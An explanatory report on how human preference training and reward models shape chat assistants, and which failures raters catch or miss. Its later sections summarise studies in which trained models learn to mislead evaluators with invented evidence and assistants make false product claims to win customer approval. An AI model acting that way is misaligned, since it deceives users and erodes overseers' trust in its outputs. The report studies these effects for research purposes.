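# Which conversational failures human preference training captures and which it misses

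## How human judgments of replies become a training signal

Preference training adjusts a language model using people's judgments about which of its replies are better. A language model continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its first training, on text from the web and elsewhere, makes it good at predicting what comes next, which is a different skill from answering a user helpfully and safely. Developers of chat assistants therefore pay people, called raters, to compare or score the model's replies, then train it to give more replies of the kind raters prefer. The replies and the raters' choices or scores make up the preference data. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

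The method appeals to developers because nobody has to define a good reply. Most people can say which of two replies they prefer, even though they could not write a formula for their preference. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF, describes the data as a proxy for that missing formula. The drawback is that, without that definition, training on raters' choices can make a failure rarer only if the failure affects those choices. This applies whether the assistant insults the user, states falsehoods, rambles, guesses at what the user meant instead of asking, drops an instruction from three turns back (a turn is one message by one party), or agrees with a mistaken belief.

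### One dialogue, from choice to trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely copied version of the procedure, which OpenAI used to produce InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate example replies to about 13,000 prompts, the texts that users submit. Raters then ranked the model's own replies to some 33,000 prompts. Finally, the developers trained the model on about 31,000 prompts using a prediction of the raters' preferences in place of human judgments.

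*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the guidance Anthropic gave its raters. In one example, a user who has a cat and has just got a dog asks how to introduce them. That message is the history; later in a conversation, the history would include every earlier turn. Reply A advises introducing the animals slowly, giving each a safe place to retreat to, and seeing a professional if serious trouble develops. Reply B says the pets sound cute and asks for a fuller description. Anthropic considered A a great response and B friendly but indirect, because the assistant could start helping without the description, so a rater who follows the guidance picks A.

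To generalise from many such choices, developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model that outputs a number instead of text. It takes in the history and a reply and returns a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard tool for ranking from paired comparisons, turns two scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it predicts that raters choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. When the model gives A a 73% chance, the penalty (minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice) is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The scores move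 much further in the second case.

For InstructGPT, each rater ranked four to nine replies to a prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. Bai and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with choices that the reward model had not seen. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data predicted these choices at close to the right rates, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

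In the last stage the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards whatever scores well. The reward model is only an approximation, and an assistant that pursues its score without limit ends up exploiting its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Leaving aside a term that preserved older skills, training for InstructGPT maximised the average of

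r(x, y) − β log( p_trained(y | x) / p_start(y | x) )

where x is the history, y the reply, p the probability that a model writes y, and β the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, the odds of writing A rather than B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With a gap of 1 and a β of 0.2, that factor is about 148. Real training need not reach the maximum, but the arithmetic shows how a preference that roughly three raters in four share can become close to a fixed habit in the assistant.

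Direct preference optimization (DPO) is designed to reach the same maximum without a separate reward model. It rearranges the relation just given so that the reward gap between A and B equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of A over B have grown. Developers put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the assistant directly until its own probabilities predict the raters' choices. DPO still relies on recorded choices, so it cannot correct a fault that those choices do not reflect.

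### What the founding projects asked raters to judge

Everything in this machinery depends on what raters take a better reply to be. Four projects published their instructions in 2022.

OpenAI's raters, about 40 contractors, looked for replies that were helpful, truthful and harmless. In borderline cases they asked themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. They put helpfulness first when rating the training data, but in the final evaluations truthfulness and harmlessness usually outranked it. The instructions Ouyang and colleagues published are those for the final evaluations. Bai and colleagues defined their criteria in much less detail. Their workers held their own conversations with the model and at every turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies, largely using their own judgment. In separate sessions they tried to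 provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), from Google, used labels on single replies instead of comparisons. Five workers judged whether a reply made sense, was specific to its context and was interesting, and three workers checked replies against a list of safety objectives. The team used these labels to filter, rank and select replies, without reinforcement learning. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) combined comparisons with labels for DeepMind's assistant Sparrow. Raters chose the best of several replies at each turn. In another task, raters tried to make the model break one of 23 short rules and then reported whether it had.

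Most of these criteria fall under four kinds of failure:

| Failure | Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Bai and colleagues (Anthropic) | Thoppilan and colleagues (LaMDA) | Glaese and colleagues (Sparrow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriateness | Unrequested sexual or violent content, denigrating a group, harmful advice | Toxic language, help with bad or illegal acts | Dangerous advice, slurs, incitement to hatred | Threats, stereotypes, sexual aggression, medical or legal advice |
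| Dishonesty | Invented details, false claims, leaving a false premise standing | Made-up facts, statistics and websites; posing as a person | Factual errors, claims that no source supports | Implausible or unsupported claims, pretending to have a body or a human life |
| Confusion | Unclear language, the wrong task, rambling | Indirect replies, needless chatter | Illogical replies, replies out of context | Nonsense, repetition, straying off topic |
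| Tone | Unkindness, lack of respect | Impoliteness, overconfidence, lack of empathy | Profanity, insensitivity about tragedies | Insults, microaggressions |
| None of these | Asking for clarification, not assuming unstated context | Drawing out information for later help | Being specific, being interesting | Making no assumptions about the user |

The sorting is rough at the edges. Glaese and colleagues, for instance, file medical and legal advice under misinformation.

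The bottom row, though short, shows that the early projects did consider clarifying questions, which settle what the other party meant. OpenAI told its raters that a helpful reply to a hopelessly confusing instruction asks for clarification. Anthropic told its raters to credit a reply that draws out information which will "make it easier for the AI to help me later on in this conversation". Both companies also gave instructions that worked against such questions. Anthropic's raters had to mark down irrelevant questions, as in the dog and cat example. OpenAI asked its raters to infer the user's intent as well as they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which are the prompts where a clarifying question is most likely to be the best reply. Raters still marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. But the yes-or-no checklist that accompanied OpenAI's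 quality scores, with entries for problems such as invented facts, missed instructions and violent content, had no entry for a reply that should have asked a clarifying question first.

### Four steps from a failure to its correction

The training procedure implies four conditions for preference training to make a failure rarer, though none of these papers lists them. The rater must be able to see the failure, it must lower the rater's judgment of the reply, some candidate replies must show it more than others, and the reward model must learn the pattern and training must act on it. This report calls a failure "captured" if it meets all four conditions. They serve as a test for comparing studies, but no experiment has validated the test as a whole.

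What raters can see depends partly on the interface. Anthropic's raters saw the whole conversation so far and chose between replies at each step, so they could notice when a reply contradicted something from four turns earlier. But they chose before seeing what either reply would lead to, and the dialogue continued only from the chosen one. A rater could credit a good question only by imagining the answer it would draw. OpenAI's raters also had not written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater could interpret a prompt differently from what its writer had meant.

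Raters may not count a fault against a reply even when it is easy to spot. Anthropic warned its raters to be very suspicious of web links, yet Bai and colleagues found that the raters often preferred replies with broken links, which they could have caught by clicking. The clearest evidence comes from Glaese and colleagues, who trained Sparrow on preferences alone. Raters preferred its replies far more often, but it also broke the rules more often. Glaese and colleagues suggest that many of the raters who supplied preferences had never done the rule task and so chose rule-breaking replies without knowing it. When raters like a fault, training on their preferences makes it more common.

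Raters also disagree with one another. OpenAI's training raters agreed 72.6% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Raw percentages overstate agreement, because two people tossing coins over a pair of replies would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

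Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, and some papers multiply it by 100. If chance agreement is one half, 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26 and 72.6% gives about 0.45. The correction lowers the score more for rare faults. Two labellers who each mark a random 5% of replies as rude will agree on 90.5% of them, so 92% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16.

A rater's choice can teach a model about a behaviour only if the candidate replies differ in that behaviour. Lambert points out that the chosen reply need not be good or even correct; it only has to be better than the alternatives shown. If both replies guess at the user's meaning, the choice between them carries no information about guessing, however much the rater dislikes it. A model that seldom asks questions will seldom produce a pair in which only one reply asks. Developers can add the missing contrast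 themselves. Glaese and colleagues added a random reply from the rest of their data to each comparison to teach Sparrow's reward model to penalise off-topic answers.

A reward model can fail to learn even a consistent pattern in people's choices. A single choice does not record which fault decided it, and rare faults supply few examples. Sparrow improved on most rules but not on those against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that too little data is one cause. They had 546 ratings for the rule on stereotypes, compared with 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings. Reward models also make outright mistakes. When Anthropic's researchers wrote a pair of replies about US presidential elections, the company's reward models strongly preferred a detailed answer with subtle errors to an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues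 note that the pair was unlike the model-written replies the reward models had learned from, which may explain the mistake.

Training then acts on one reply at a time. For InstructGPT, each round of reinforcement learning consisted of a prompt, a single reply and a reward. Sparrow was trained on longer conversations, partly by playing both user and assistant, but each statement still received only its own reward. Glaese and colleagues call the reward for search queries "myopic" and note that it could in principle include the reward for the answer that follows. Clarifying questions have the same problem. If a question makes the assistant's next reply much better, that reply's reward rises, but the question's reward still depends only on how it was scored when asked. A reward model can still score good questions highly if raters foresaw their benefit and chose them.

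### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

Developers now combine human choices with other signals, including those from LLM judges, which are language models that stand in for raters. Anthropic took an early step in this direction with *Constitutional AI* (2022), which kept human choices for helpfulness but used a model's judgments of harmlessness. Judges need instructions just as raters do, and the instructions can be very similar. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a judge model decided whether a reply was offensive or discriminatory, aided a dangerous or illegal act, or gave consequential advice without care. Some developers have judges score replies against rubrics, written lists of criteria that can include faults an overall preference leaves out.

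For some tasks, a program can judge replies instead of a person. In mathematics, a correct answer can serve as the chosen reply and an incorrect one as the rejected reply. Lambert also describes pairs built around a checkable constraint, such as a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Such a program avoids the errors people make when they are tired or dislike being contradicted, but it tests only what it was written to check. A correct answer to a sum reveals little about how the assistant handles a vague request.

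Human preference data is still used and still expensive. Lambert puts a small contract, with about six weeks of deliveries, at around $500,000. Companies also collect preferences from ordinary users, by showing them two replies or thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, though some use the results only for evaluation. Lambert says that in longer conversations developers normally collect a preference only on the last reply. He also reports that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, he says, no open model has been released with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outside researchers know more about what raters judged in 2022 than about what they judge now.

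## Ten kinds of error tested against one quality score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied which errors lower people's opinion of a reply. They had one group of people score replies for overall quality and another mark ten types of error in the same replies, then checked which errors went with low scores. They based the list of errors on reasons that raters in earlier research had given for their scores, on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation (be truthful, say as much as is needed and no more), and on what users of commercial products care about, such as needless refusals.

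| Error type | What raters looked for | Texts marked |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | False claims, whatever the request said | 6.0% |
| Inconsistency | Misrepresenting information in the request | 5.7% |
| Relevance | Going off topic | 5.2% |
| Repetition | Repeating phrases or list items | 2.8% |
| Formatting | Ignoring a required format or length | 2.6% |
| Refusal | Declining a reasonable request | 1.9% |
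| Contradiction | Contradicting itself | 1.6% |
| Fluency | Bad grammar or spelling | 1.1% |
| Scope | Posing as a person, or offering to do things a chatbot cannot do | 0.7% |
| Harmful | Unsafe or offensive content | 0.3% |

The percentages are averages over the study's five sources of text. Four were language models from 2023: MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct, and two sizes of Cohere's commercial model Command. The fifth was a set of reference texts from the datasets that supplied the prompts. The prompts asked for a summary of a news article, a product description or step-by-step instructions.

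### Which errors lowered the score

Crowdworkers judged 900 texts, two at a time. One group marked whether each type of error was present and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The other group scored each text from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important, imagining that they had sent the prompt themselves. Hosking and colleagues then used a Lasso regression to predict each text's score from its errors, subtracting a fixed weight for each error present. Lasso penalises large weights, so an error that does little to improve the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero.

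Six of the ten error types lowered the quality score, and refusal lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency had much less effect. Rarity cannot explain this, because raters marked these two errors more often than any others. The people scoring quality may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not minded, and the regression cannot distinguish between the two. Some evidence suggests they missed them. Nobody told them to look anything up, and even the people marking errors agreed less about factual mistakes than about refusal, which is easy to spot. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.64 for factuality and 0.94 for refusal.

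The four types with no weight were also the rarest, which by the rates in the table makes them contradiction, fluency, scope and harmful content. (Hosking and colleagues put them at under 1% of texts, though their own figures average slightly more for two of them.) It would be a mistake to conclude that raters do not care about harmful or garbled replies. Take a fault that appears in a share p of the texts, independently of the other faults. In the standard software version of Lasso, with the penalty of 0.01 that the study used, its weight comes out as

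weight = drop in score − 0.01 / (p(1 − p))

or as zero if that is negative. A fault found in 1% of texts must therefore lower scores by more than a full point before it registers at all. For harmful content the threshold is over three points. The average text scored about 3.7, so harmfulness would have received no weight even if raters had given every harmful text a 1. For factual errors the penalty takes off less than 0.2 points. The study gives good evidence that factual errors count for little and almost no evidence about harm.

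Raters did not judge each kind of error fully independently either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a proper reply with one written for a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced reply lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked misplaced replies more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of a reply and then find faults to match it.

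Asking raters to mark errors also made those errors count for more in their overall scores. These raters gave their overall score last, and for almost every error type it followed the marked errors more closely than the other group's scores did. Developers could therefore make preference data reflect factual accuracy somewhat better by having raters check for it before they choose.

### Confident wording and missed errors

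Hosking and colleagues then tested whether the wording of a reply affects people's ability to see its errors. They focused mainly on assertiveness, meaning how confident a reply sounds regardless of whether it is right. They generated 1,500 new texts, most of them with a hidden instruction about style. The four instructions were to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use a child's vocabulary, and to use an expert's. The researchers also added Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, to the four earlier models. Separate groups scored quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity. To estimate the true error rates, the three researchers checked a subset of 300 examples for each error type themselves.

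| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, raters | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Confident tone | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Raters marked cautious replies as wrong most often and confident ones least often, while the researchers found errors most often in confident replies and least often in cautious ones. The researchers found about eleven times as many factual errors as the raters did in confident replies, but less than twice as many in cautious replies. Cautious replies contained fewer errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. These figures exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24% of replies.

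Complexity had a weaker effect. Raters marked factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex replies, though the researchers found more of them in the simple ones.

The researchers labelled only 300 examples across five conditions, or about 60 for each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three replies. That is too few to show that telling a model to sound confident makes it err more. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between their error rates and the raters' is much larger than either problem is likely to explain, and it widened as replies became more confident, for both inconsistency and factual errors.

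More assertive replies also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues note that the direction of cause is unclear, since people may perceive a good answer as a confident one. Raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each reply was, which adds to the doubt because a persuasive reply is almost by definition a good one. The hidden instructions give somewhat better evidence of cause, since replies with the cautious instruction received the lowest quality scores and the confident instruction raised scores slightly.

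If raters prefer confident replies and miss the errors in them, training on their choices should make a model more confident. The study's evidence for this effect is much weaker than its evidence about raters. In a comparison that Hosking and colleagues call preliminary, Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same level of quality. But the two models differ in size, maker and data, and developers had tuned both on human preferences, Llama 2 through RLHF and Command by a different method. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere, which makes Command. The paper's example is mixed too. Asked how to make sloe gin, with no instruction about tone, Command gave a recipe, while Llama 2 warned that making it at home might be illegal and suggested buying an alternative.

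The study is less informative about conversation because each text was a single reply to a single prompt, with no earlier turn to forget. According to the raters' instructions, the prompt would usually make the task clear, so there was seldom anything to clarify. None of the ten error types covers a reply that guesses at an ambiguous request, so the study could not have detected whether raters object to such guesses.

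### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the missing step directly by showing people the output of the same model before and after training. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model with either a reward model built for that task or a general one trained on the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because they had seen people check programs with a few simple tests.

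They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and access to the passage, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. After training they approved the model's output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the output was hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers that they accepted rose sharply, as measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

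| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the model more persuasive. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers were often muddled, and in one case it began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented evidence that looked relevant, including statistics that one evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Its wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The evaluators spent as long on the trained model's output as before, or slightly longer, so they were not putting in less effort.

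Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original experiment's code and found that its training differed greatly from ordinary RLHF. The experiment had become a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. On the reading task, the software cut each story off so early that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

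They then fixed the version with the general reward model by giving both models the full story, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original version it had stayed near chance (50%). When they kept the new model but removed the story, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that the missing story was the main obstacle to learning.

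The criticism is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of three settings and did not repeat the human study. Nobody has measured whether people accept more wrong answers from the repaired model. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a milder fault that may explain less of the result. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design because real raters cannot read everything either, but their paper had not mentioned this. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often that happens in normal practice.

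The human results still support a narrower claim. People accepted more wrong answers from a model whose reward depended on plausibility and hardly at all on truth. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often. So the outcome depends on whether whoever supplies the reward can check the answer.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop where an assistant advised a customer choosing among three products. The assistant could see a table of the products' features, but the customer had to rely on the assistant's description and had almost no way to check it. They measured the customer's satisfaction with the conversation and the value of the resulting purchase. The value was −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product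 divided by the price paid. As the assistant trained on the customer's immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the value of the purchases fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted the false claims behind this result. They measured how often the assistant told customers that the cheapest product had the feature they had asked for. Where the table showed that it didn't, the rate rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% after. Where the table left the matter open, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers about the features suggest that it still largely tracked the truth after training, even though its statements to customers no longer did.

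These numbers are dramatic, but the feedback came from a language model rather than people. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and rated the conversations, and the assistants were smaller models from 2023 and 2024. The customer also gave its rating before learning whether the product was any good. When Liang and colleagues changed only the timing, simulating the outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating, satisfaction and the value of purchases rose together.

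A preference for confident wording can also enter through the reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available, on questions of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They began some answers with a hedge saying that the speaker was not entirely sure. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The study tested finished reward models, not the people whose choices trained them, so it does not show where the preference came from.

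The hedging bias turned out to be fairly easy to reduce. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, h, before it computes a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct answers, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction p that stands for hedging. They then removed that direction before the model computed its score:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

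where p · h measures how much hedging h contains. After the change, each reward model preferred direct answers on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, and hedged answers on questions where it had not. The models evidently held some information about their own reliability that the bias against hedging had been drowning out.

Corrections of this kind can overshoot. Older reward models tended to favour long answers, and developers of several newer ones curated their training data to remove that bias. Fein and colleagues found that some of the newer models penalise length so heavily that they score a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

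## What raters say they want and what their choices reward

Developers can find out what people value in a reply by asking them or by studying which replies they choose. Preference training relies on choices, while settings pages and custom instructions rely on what users say about themselves. If the two disagree, training on choices may give an assistant habits that its raters would never have asked for.

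### Stated priorities in the PRISM data

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared raters' stated priorities with their choices in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Their analysis covers 1,396 people living in 35 countries, who first rated the importance of various qualities in an AI's replies from 0 to 100. Helpfulness (90), factuality (89) and fluency (87) had the highest average ratings, followed by safety (81), a range of viewpoints (76), creativity (70) and agreement with the participant's own values (54). Most participants then held about six conversations. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

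To find out what the scores rewarded, Chen and colleagues had a program measure twelve features of each reply. Seven were text proxies, rough stand-ins for the qualities in the survey. The proxy for factuality counted numbers and capitalised words, and the proxy for safety counted cautionary phrases. The other five covered things the survey never mentioned: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise of the user, and refusals or disclaimers. A regression then estimated a weight β for each feature:

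score = conversation baseline + Σ β_k x_k + model effect + position effect + error

Here x_k is how far the reply was above or below the other replies to the same message on feature k, in standard deviations. Each comparison involves one person and one message, so generous raters and easy questions do not distort the weights.

Length had the largest effect. A reply one standard deviation longer than average scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the message added 3.7 points, lists and headings 1.9, and coherence 1.6. Refusals and disclaimers lowered scores by 2.1 points, and cautionary phrases made almost no difference. These effects are modest compared with the 52 points that a participant's scores for the replies to one message typically spanned. The median reply was only 57 words long, and PRISM capped the length, so the preference for longer replies may not hold for replies of several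 hundred words.

Chen and colleagues then let each weight depend on the participant's stated priorities by replacing β_k with β_k + γ_k S_k, where S_k is how highly the participant ranked quality k relative to the other six. A positive γ would mean that people who say they care about a quality also reward it more. For the text proxies, the average γ was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25), so stated priorities had no detectable effect on the weights.

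This result may reflect poor proxies rather than people not knowing what they want. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite first reply had done on each quality. Their ratings of factuality were almost unrelated to the count of numbers and capitalised words, and their ratings of safety were almost unrelated to the count of cautionary phrases, though they tended to rate longer replies as more factual. Chen and colleagues therefore tried measuring each model's qualities by the average ratings that other participants had given it. The average γ rose to 0.93. Participants who ranked a quality highly gave relatively higher scores to models that other people found strong on it. The effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately mismatched priorities and qualities.

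The second measure also has problems. It describes models rather than individual replies and draws only on replies that participants had chosen, and models that did well on one quality tended to do well on all of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently checked whether the replies were correct or whether refusals were appropriate. The study therefore gives good evidence that length and formatting affect scores, but it cannot show how much participants rewarded accuracy.

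Participants' comments about length predicted how much weight they gave it in later conversations, but their rankings of the seven abstract qualities did not. In comments after their conversations, at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed replies and 7% for shorter ones. An independent coder's check suggested that the automatic search behind these figures found only about a fifth of such requests. Participants who had asked for shorter replies gave length less weight in later conversations, while those who had asked for longer replies gave it more.

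Personal information nevertheless did little to improve predictions of individual choices. A model fitted to everyone's scores put 65.8% of unseen pairs in the right order. Adding a participant's stated priorities did not detectably improve that figure, and adding their comments raised it by 0.13 percentage points. Tastes seem to differ in stable ways, especially over length, but six conversations are too few to measure one person's tastes accurately.

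### Recovering criteria from choices

Chen and colleagues had to choose beforehand which features to measure, as Hosking and colleagues did with their ten error types. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, a method for finding features without a preset list.

The method starts with an embedding model, which turns each reply into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its content. Subtracting reply B's list from reply A's represents how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few components, then expresses these differences using 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair.

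The features are only numbers at this stage, so a language model names each one. It reads five pairs of replies in which the feature is strongly active and describes how the replies in each pair differ, such as in their use of emojis. A second model uses that description to label 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with the feature's values.

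The last step relates each feature to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

The feature's value z is positive if A shows it more than B and negative if A shows it less, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Because the formula accounts for length separately, β reflects how the feature relates to choices between equally long replies. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, the difference in the predicted chance that raters choose a reply when it shows the feature more than its rival rather than less.

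They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The table shows some features from five of the datasets. HH-RLHF contains the choices that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, and LMArena was formerly called Chatbot Arena. Community Alignment, like PRISM, asked people to start conversations about their values. The Reddit dataset uses votes on users' comments instead of choices between model replies.

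| Aspect | Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Refusals | LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Refusals | PRISM | Will not give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Tone | PRISM | Neutral and formal | +9 |
| Tone | Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
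| Tone | Community Alignment | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Certainty | HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Certainty | PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Certainty | Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Formatting | LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Formatting | Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |

The preference for formatting was the most consistent of these. Raters across the datasets favoured structured replies over plain prose, even after the adjustment for length. The average rater in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

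Preferences about tone depended on the setting. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters liked informality, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other general feature that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. Both preferences may be reasonable, since many of PRISM's conversations were about subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to offend.

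The conflict over refusals is more serious. Anthropic's workers judged harmfulness in dedicated sessions, and their data favour replies that refuse unethical requests. LMArena's voters judged replies to their own prompts and voted against refusals more than any other feature. Movva and colleagues found that, in the pairs with the highest values of this feature, one reply was typically a correct refusal of a toxic request, while the other often contained unsafe material. The voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe reply. PRISM shows a third pattern, in which participants disliked both strong opinions and refusals to take any position, and favoured replies that gave a balanced discussion of contested subjects.

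Movva and colleagues showed that a reward model trained on LMArena's choices learns the preference against refusals. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard set of comparisons, the model identified the safe reply only 8.9% of the time, while guessing would have achieved 25%. When they swapped the chosen and rejected replies in the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the anti-refusal feature, its accuracy on those questions rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests. Developers who mix LMArena's data with HH-RLHF train the reward model on contradictory preferences about refusals.

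The features only correlate with raters' choices, and some are misleading. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, even though three-quarters of the raters placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that these replies lost because sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant.

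WIMHF also leaves much of people's choices unexplained, particularly in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues measured prediction with AUC, a score on which guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The features reached 0.587 on HH-RLHF, compared with 0.789 for an ordinary reward model, so they achieved less than a third of the reward model's improvement over guessing. One likely reason is that the features come from the replies alone. They can capture an abrupt tone or a bulleted list, but not directly whether a reply ignored an instruction from an earlier turn.

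### Written principles and editable preferences

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) instead uses a language model to infer the reasons for people's choices, turning a preference dataset into a short list of written principles. This reverses *Constitutional AI*, which starts with principles and uses them to judge replies. The model reads individual pairs of replies and proposes principles that might explain each choice. The method then groups similar proposals and ranks them by checking them against the data.

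Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, using each method's ten leading features from each of five datasets. After adjusting for length and the method's other features, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50 principles. Inverse Constitutional AI did not identify LMArena voters' preferences for unsafe replies and heavy formatting. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, eight of each method's ten features predicted choices. When both sets were put into a single regression, all eight principles remained predictive, but only four of WIMHF's features did. The comparison comes from WIMHF's own developers, who say the methods may complement each other because the principles are broader. A principle such as answering directly and with specifics is easy to read but doesn't show the smaller habits that training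 might exaggerate.

*SEAL* (2024) examines a later stage of training by regressing a reward model's scores, rather than people's choices, on labelled features of the replies. Running both kinds of regression on one dataset could help show whether a bias came from the raters or arose during the reward model's training.

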